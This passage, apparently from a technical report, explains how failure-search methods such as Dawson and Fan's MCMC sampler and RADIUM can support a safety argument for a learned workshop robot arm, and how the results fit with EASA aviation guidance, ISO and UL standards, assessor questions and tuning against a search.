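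These numbers hold only for failures like the planted ones. Finding every planted failure caused by a combination of friction and mass is no evidence that the search would find one caused by a loose camera cable, and the search cannot find a failure that depends on a factor it doesn't include. The tester also needs to plant abrupt failures. The search can follow the score towards faults that worsen gradually, so testing it only on those makes it look better than it is.

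Real faults make more convincing tests than invented ones because the tester didn't design them. The developer can keep old versions of the policy whose failures are already known and run the search on them. The aircraft study ended up with such a check by accident. There seem to be no published studies that plant failures in a robot policy to measure how well a search finds them, so the tester can't take a typical search power from the literature.

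### When every predicted failure seems repaired

An empty result can be especially misleading after a repair. In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) compared three methods of predicting and repairing failures, then tested the repaired systems on 100,000 random cases. In two kinds of problem, keeping a swarm of drones in radio contact and running a power grid, two of the methods "falsely indicate" that they have repaired every failure they predicted. The repaired systems still had a long tail of failures in the random cases.

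Domain randomization improves the system against randomly drawn conditions. Adversarial gradient descent alternates between making the conditions worse and making the system better. Because it follows the steepest local direction, it can settle on one bad case and miss others.

The third method is Dawson and Fan's own, which samples failures instead of looking for the single worst one. If J(y) is a cost that rises as a run goes worse, and p(y) is the probability density of condition y in use, the sampler visits conditions in proportion to

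p(y) × e^J(y)

A condition that is ten times rarer than another but has a cost 3 higher is visited e³/10, or about two, times as often. The sampler therefore returns conditions from many different places that are both fairly likely and bad.

To draw from this distribution, the method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the conditions in small random steps:

1. It starts several chains at conditions drawn from real use.
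2. Each chain proposes a nearby condition, and the simulator runs there.
3. If the value of the formula is higher at the new condition, the chain moves there.
4. If the value is lower, the chain moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two values, and otherwise stays.

A step to a condition with half the value is accepted half of the time, so a chain can leave one failure region and reach another. A faster version uses the gradient of the simulator's output to bias each step towards worse conditions, and adjusts the acceptance rule to correct for that bias.

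If two failure regions are far apart with safe conditions between them, a chain may still get stuck in one. A single step into the gap that lowers the value by a factor of e¹⁰ succeeds about once in 22,000 tries. The method can reduce this risk by starting with p(y) alone and slowly increasing the effect of the cost.

After each round of sampling, the method also samples new settings for the system, favouring those that do well on the predicted failures. It then predicts failures for the new settings and repeats the cycle. In Dawson and Fan's tests, only this method accurately predicted the repaired systems' worst results on the 100,000 random cases. Dawson and Fan ran the comparison themselves, and drones and power grids involve no grasping, so the result doesn't show that the sampler would do as well on the workshop arm. They also tried it on an arm that pushes a bottle aside without knocking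 it over, and the repaired policy worked on a real Franka arm.

A sampler run that finds no failures doesn't prove the policy is safe either. Dawson and Fan prove that the sampler converges quickly if the cost is smooth enough, but they note that this smoothness is hard to verify in general and doesn't hold for rigid contact.

*RADIUM*, by Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), extends the method to policies that use camera images. It also changes the weighting so that extra severity counts for little once a run has failed, and failures are sampled mostly according to how likely they are in use. RADIUM renews the list of failures after every repair, because each repair makes the old list out of date. Dawson and colleagues check the result on 1,000 random simulated cases.

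They also tested a camera-guided driving policy on a one-tenth-scale model race car, drawing conditions at random from the same distribution as in simulation.

| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 4.4% | 25% |
| After repair | 0.6% | 5% |

Dawson and colleagues describe the repaired policy as five times safer on hardware, but that figure rests on one failure compared with five. If the repair had done nothing, a difference at least this large in its favour would still occur about 9% of the time. The evidence for a gap between simulation and hardware is stronger. If the real car's failure rate were the simulated 4.4%, five or more failures in 20 runs would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The real car therefore almost certainly fails more often than the simulated one. Similarly, an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate,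 from 3,000 simulated rollouts without a failure, could be several times too low for the real arm.

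## Using search results in a safety argument

The workshop owner may have a list of confirmed failures, a failure rate estimated from random draws, and a search of the newest version of the policy that found no failures. None of these is enough on its own to decide whether the arm can start work. The safety argument has to connect each result to a specific claim and state the remaining doubts.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

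The argument starts from a broad claim, such as "the arm is safe enough for this workshop". Nobody can test that directly, so the author splits it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, such as a set of rollouts or a measurement. The author also has to justify the split, because the broad claim may be false even if every test is sound. For example, the author might write one claim per hazard but forget that a dropped part can land on someone's foot.

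A doubt, which safety engineers often call a defeater, is a specific reason why a claim may be false or why the evidence may not support it. For example, 3,000 clean rollouts in simulation might support the claim that the arm never grips with more than 60 N. One confirmed rollout at 66 N would disprove the claim. If the tester instead learns that the simulated force sensor ignores one finger, the claim may still be true, but the 3,000 rollouts no longer support it. A failure search looks for rollouts like the one at 66 N, while planted failures and hardware checks can expose problems like the faulty sensor.

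The author can answer a doubt with new evidence, narrow the claim until the doubt no longer applies, or record the doubt as open. An assessor should worry if an argument about a learned policy lists no open doubts.

### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| A named hazard is controlled | The confirmed cause, a measure against it, tests of that measure with the hazard present, and a new search for ways around it | The original failing scene now passes |
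| The failure rate is below a limit | A fixed number of random draws from real use, all counted, or search results weighted by known probabilities | The share of search rollouts that succeeded |
| The operating conditions are covered | A list of factors and ranges with reasons, tests in every bin or combination of bins, and an estimate of how often real use falls outside the ranges | A large number of rollouts that a search chose |
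| A search of stated power found no failure of a given kind | A definition of that kind, the budget, the results of every run, and the share of planted failures that the same search found | An empty search of unknown power |

Confirmed failures don't by themselves refute a claim about a failure rate, because a search may keep choosing conditions that rarely occur. Treating them as a refutation is a mistake, but treating a low overall rate as proof that a named hazard is controlled is more dangerous. At a thousand picks a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would allow one crushed finger a day.

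When a search finds no failures, the safety argument should state what was searched and how well the search found known faults. An assessor can check a claim such as "In 3,000 simulated rollouts of version 14, a search that had found 18 of 20 planted grip faults found no grip above 60 N." An empty search does not support the broader claim that "the arm has no grip failures."

### Search tools in aviation guidance

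Aviation guidance on machine learning mentions search tools. In March 2024, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper, which lists objectives for companies seeking approval for a system with a learned component and suggests ways to meet them. Objective LM-13 is to verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions. EASA expects tests at the edges of the operating conditions (such as snow or fog for a camera system), tests outside them, and "adversarial" tests, which it describes as "cases that are not based on the requirements" but may affect the model's behaviour. It adds that optimization tools could "mimic an adversary searching for an input attacking the ML model", and that the developer could then retrain the model on the inputs they find.

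This supports the use of failure search but leaves most of a robot tester's questions open. LM-13 sets no budget or minimum search power, and doesn't cover what a company may claim after an empty search. EASA's adversary also changes a single input, such as one camera image, whereas a rollout contains a long series of images and actions. An arm may recover from one bad action, or fail after many that are each slightly off. EASA's example of a formal method is mixed-integer linear programming, in which a solver treats the network as a set of equations and looks for the worst input. EASA notes that such methods still seem "limited to local evaluations", and VLA models with billions of parameters are far too large to solve exactly.

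The objectives also cover the version that runs on the machine less fully than the trained model. Developers often compress a network to fit the robot's computer. EASA wants them to check that this hasn't harmed the model's properties and to repeat the robustness tests on the converted version. But the suggested tests for that version (objective IMP-10) include only edge cases and cases outside the operating conditions, not adversarial ones. The search could therefore miss a failure that appears only after compression. The workshop tester should run the search on the version that will control the arm.

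Another objective, LM-16, includes measuring performance over all pairs of operating parameters. Eight factors with ten bins each give 28 pairs of factors and 2,800 pairs of bins. Each rollout covers 28 pairs of bins, so about 120 well-chosen rollouts can cover them all. At least one of these would test a part in both the heaviest and the slipperiest bins, but if the arm drops such parts half of the time, one rollout misses the fault half of the time. When a fault needs three particular bins together, 120 rollouts reach it at most 12% of the time, because three factors have 1,000 combinations of bins. Covering all pairs is a sensible minimum, and a search can then look for faults that need three or more factors.

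The guidance was also written for aircraft and air traffic, and EASA says it isn't yet definitive. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. An arm that works by itself is closer to what EASA calls advanced automation. EASA (2026) added that category, along with reinforcement learning, in a proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until August 12, 2026. In November 2025, EASA separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency expects to extend that proposal later to reinforcement learning and generative models. Many VLA models generate their actions from random noise, so the specifications may not cover them until then.

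### Standards for roads and factories

Car makers use ISO 21448 for hazards that arise although nothing has broken, for example when a camera system misreads a scene. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and try to shrink the group that is both hazardous and unknown. Confirming a failure found by search moves that scenario out of the group. The number of scenarios moved doesn't show how many are left, but two independent searches can give a rough estimate. If one finds ten kinds of failure, the other finds eight, and five appear in both, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 5 = 16, three more than the 13 found. Searches usually miss some of the same failures, for instance because they vary the same factors, so the true total is probably higher.

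UL 4600, written mainly for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case, or written safety argument. The University of York's AMLAS method isn't tied to one kind of machine. It covers a learned component's safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, with a template argument for each stage. Search results belong in the verification stage. If the developer retrains on the failures, the training set changes, so the developer has to revisit the data stage of the argument.

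ISO 10218 covers industrial robots in factories and the installations around them. Kim writes that it gives little guidance on validating learned policies, but cites the 2011 edition, which ISO replaced in 2025. The EU Machinery Regulation sets essential safety requirements for machines sold in the EU and leaves most test methods to technical standards. The workshop owner can use established methods to test guards and emergency stops, but will have to justify the tests of the policy in the safety argument.

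### An example argument for the workshop arm

The three groups of failures rated earlier (dim light, heavy and oily parts, and a hand near the part) each call for a different response.

The developer retrains the policy for dim light, and the tester draws 150 new dim scenes at random. If the policy succeeds in all of them, its failure rate in dim light is below 2%, with 95% confidence, down from 10%. A brighter lamp might reduce failures as much without changing the policy. Retraining should come first, because it makes all earlier tests of the policy out of date.

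**A lower weight limit.** The owner can't easily exclude oily parts, because the arm can't sense oil before it grips, but a scale can exclude heavy ones. Suppose the scale sends everything above 1.5 kg to a person, who then picks about 20 parts a day by hand. The tester runs 300 heavy parts over the scale and it diverts them all, so it misses fewer than 1% of them. The arm used to drop a heavy, oily part about once in 3 days, so such drops should now happen less than once in 300 days. The tester also has to run oily parts just under 1.5 kg, because the arm may drop those too.

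An owner can easily set such a limit in the wrong place, as Kim's example of a Franka arm with a hand-written controller shows. Kim proposes operating limits of friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kg, but the controller succeeds only half of the time at a friction of 0.49. On Kim's fitted curve, a part that just meets both limits has about a one-in-three chance of success. Kim's pass mark for deployment is a 92% success rate, and on the same curve even a 100-gram part needs a friction of about 1.1 to reach it. An owner should start from an acceptable failure rate and work back to the limit.

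**A guard for hands.** Retraining would be a poor answer because the owner would need so much evidence that it had worked. A hand is near the part about once a day, or about 2,500 times in ten years of 250 working days each. To show with 95% confidence that the arm would close on a hand less than once in that time on average, the tester would need about 7,500 rollouts with a dummy hand and no failures. At Cowling's pace of 50 seconds each, that would take 104 hours on the real arm, and the tester would have to repeat it after every retraining.

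A light curtain, which stops the arm when something breaks a beam, makes the safety claim independent of the policy. If a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the curtain has to be at least 60 cm away, plus an allowance for reaching through it. The tester measures the stopping time at full speed with the heaviest permitted part. The search is then used to look for ways the robot could hurt someone despite the curtain, such as throwing a part through it.

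The scale and curtain tests stay valid when the developer changes the policy, as long as the arm's controller caps its speed whatever the policy commands. The failure rate and the empty search have to come from the final version. The finished argument might contain these lines:

| Claim | Evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The arm doesn't close on a hand | Measured stopping time and distance of the curtain | Someone may reach over the curtain |
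| Parts above 1.5 kg don't reach the arm | The scale diverted 300 of 300 | The scale may drift between checks |
| The arm fails in at most 1% of the remaining picks | 4 failures in 1,500 random draws, an upper limit of 0.6% | The draws were simulated and based on one month of parts |
| A search of stated power found no grip above 60 N | An empty search of 3,000 rollouts, with 18 of 20 planted faults found | The true miss rate could be as high as 28%, and real faults may be harder to find |

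Testing on the real arm would reduce the doubt about simulation. A run of 300 random picks would take about four hours and, if none failed, would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1% without relying on a simulator.

Records from daily use can also support or undermine the argument. Kim suggests tracking the success rate over the last 100 picks and raising a warning when it falls by 5%. That suits an arm that fails often. An arm whose failure rate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% would average only 1.5 failures per 100 picks, so the warning would rarely trigger. Over 5,000 picks, about a week's work, the expected number of failures would rise from 15 to 75, which is easy to detect.

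### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor usually sees a summary of the search, written by people who want the robot approved. These questions show whether the summary supports the claim:

- **Which conditions could the search change?** The assessor needs every factor and range, the reasons for leaving others out, the formula for the failure score, and the rules for discarding scenes, such as Q-DEG's rule for scenes in which every rollout fails.
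- **How many rollouts did it use?** The number should include repeats and starting points, with the number of different scenes given separately.
- **What happened in all the other runs?** The assessor should ask for the log of every search, including those that crashed or that someone stopped early. A tester who repeats a search and reports only the best run will sooner or later have a clean one to show.
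- **How many planted failures did the search find?** The assessor should also check that this test was blind and had the same settings and budget as the real search.
- **Which version of the policy was it?** A checksum, a short code computed from the file, identifies the network's weights. The camera calibration, the control software and any step that rephrases instructions also affect the behaviour. EASA's objectives for managing versions include change control, reproducibility and archiving, so that someone else can repeat a test later.
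- **Who ran the search?** EASA wants quality checks "with the required independence level". The developer can run the main search if an independent tester repeats part of it with other random seeds.

EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, gives a rule for AI-based tools in aviation. A tool may not need formal approval if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but it should be approved if people rely on the output without such a check. The rule also fits failure search well. A tester can rerun a reported failure to see whether it is real, so it hardly matters how the search found it. If a search finds no failures, there is nothing to rerun, so the assessor has to examine the search itself.

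The same paper lists questions that an authority can ask an applicant, including what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the evidence links to the safety assessment. The applicant could answer the last question by listing each confirmed failure in the argument, with the owner's response to it.

### Tuning against the search

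If an authority accepts any robot arm in which a particular search tool finds no failures, developers will run the tool themselves and repair what it finds until it finds nothing. This pass mark rewards them for removing the failures that the tool can find, while the others remain.

To pass the test built into Kim's tool, a policy must succeed in at least 92% of scenes, never collide, drop at most 3% of parts, and stay within set margins of a baseline for speed and missed grasps. Kim suggests that developers retrain a policy on the failures the tool finds, then test it again with the same tool. Kim's evaluation of VLA models uses 68 scenes. A policy that collides in 1% of such scenes would complete all 68 without a collision about half the time.

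The same problem affects the scores used to train robot policies, because training pushes a policy toward behavior that the score wrongly rewards. Wan and colleagues propose measuring the improvement twice, once with the training score and once with a panel of scores not used in training. The second gain divided by the first shows how much of the improvement is real. They add that the ratio is unreliable when the first gain is small.

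The idea also applies to searches. The retraining results from Zhao and colleagues make the calculation possible because they include scenes from a second search, plain CMA-ES.

| VLA model | Gain in Q-DEG scenes | Gain in CMA-ES scenes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 43.8 points | 3.0 points | 0.07 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 21.9 points | 30.0 points | 1.37 |
| π0-FAST | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | too small to tell |

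Almost none of π0.5's improvement carried over, while all of OpenVLA-OFT's did. An assessor who had seen only the Q-DEG scenes would have concluded that retraining worked better for π0.5. Both sets of scenes came from searches against the original models, so results on them don't show what either search would find if run against the retrained models.

Tuning also makes the measured power of a search out of date. Suppose a policy has ten faults and the search can find eight of them, so its power is 80%. Once the developer repairs those eight, the search has zero power to find the two that remain. Wan and colleagues make a similar point that error margins a developer calibrates before training stop holding once the policy has trained against the score.

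A pass mark can distort the search as well as the policy. If approval requires that a search find no failures, a developer who is allowed to choose the search tool has a reason to choose a weak one, narrow the range of conditions it searches, or run fewer trials. The comparison of falsification tools showed that the choice of tool can determine whether a search finds any failures.

There are good replies to these objections, though none removes the problem entirely. One is that the purpose of searching is to find failures and repair them, and an arm that no longer drops oily parts is better whatever the developer's motive. This is true of real repairs, but it doesn't justify treating the same tool's next search as independent evidence if it finds no failures.

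A more practical reply is to have an independent tester run a second search, hidden from the developer, on the final version. This search should use a different algorithm and, where possible, a different failure score, because a flaw in a score affects every search that uses it. The authority can publish the method and the ranges but keep the seeds and the planted failures secret until the decision. Afterwards it gives the developer every failing scene, so that the developer can check that each one was solvable and matched its instruction. The developer can then train on those scenes, and the tester uses new ones for the next version. If the developer can submit unlimited versions, the verdicts reveal information about even a secret search, so the authority has to count the attempts and tighten the standard each time.

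The authority could also base the pass mark on fresh random draws from real use instead of a search. If the model of real use is right, a developer can only tune to these draws by making the arm better at its real work. But random draws rarely include severe failures such as a crushed finger, so the authority still needs to search for those. It can block approval after a confirmed severe failure until the owner has dealt with it, and give a search that finds nothing only as much weight as its measured power justifies. Since a weak search would rarely block anything, the authority should also set a minimum power and choose who runs the search.
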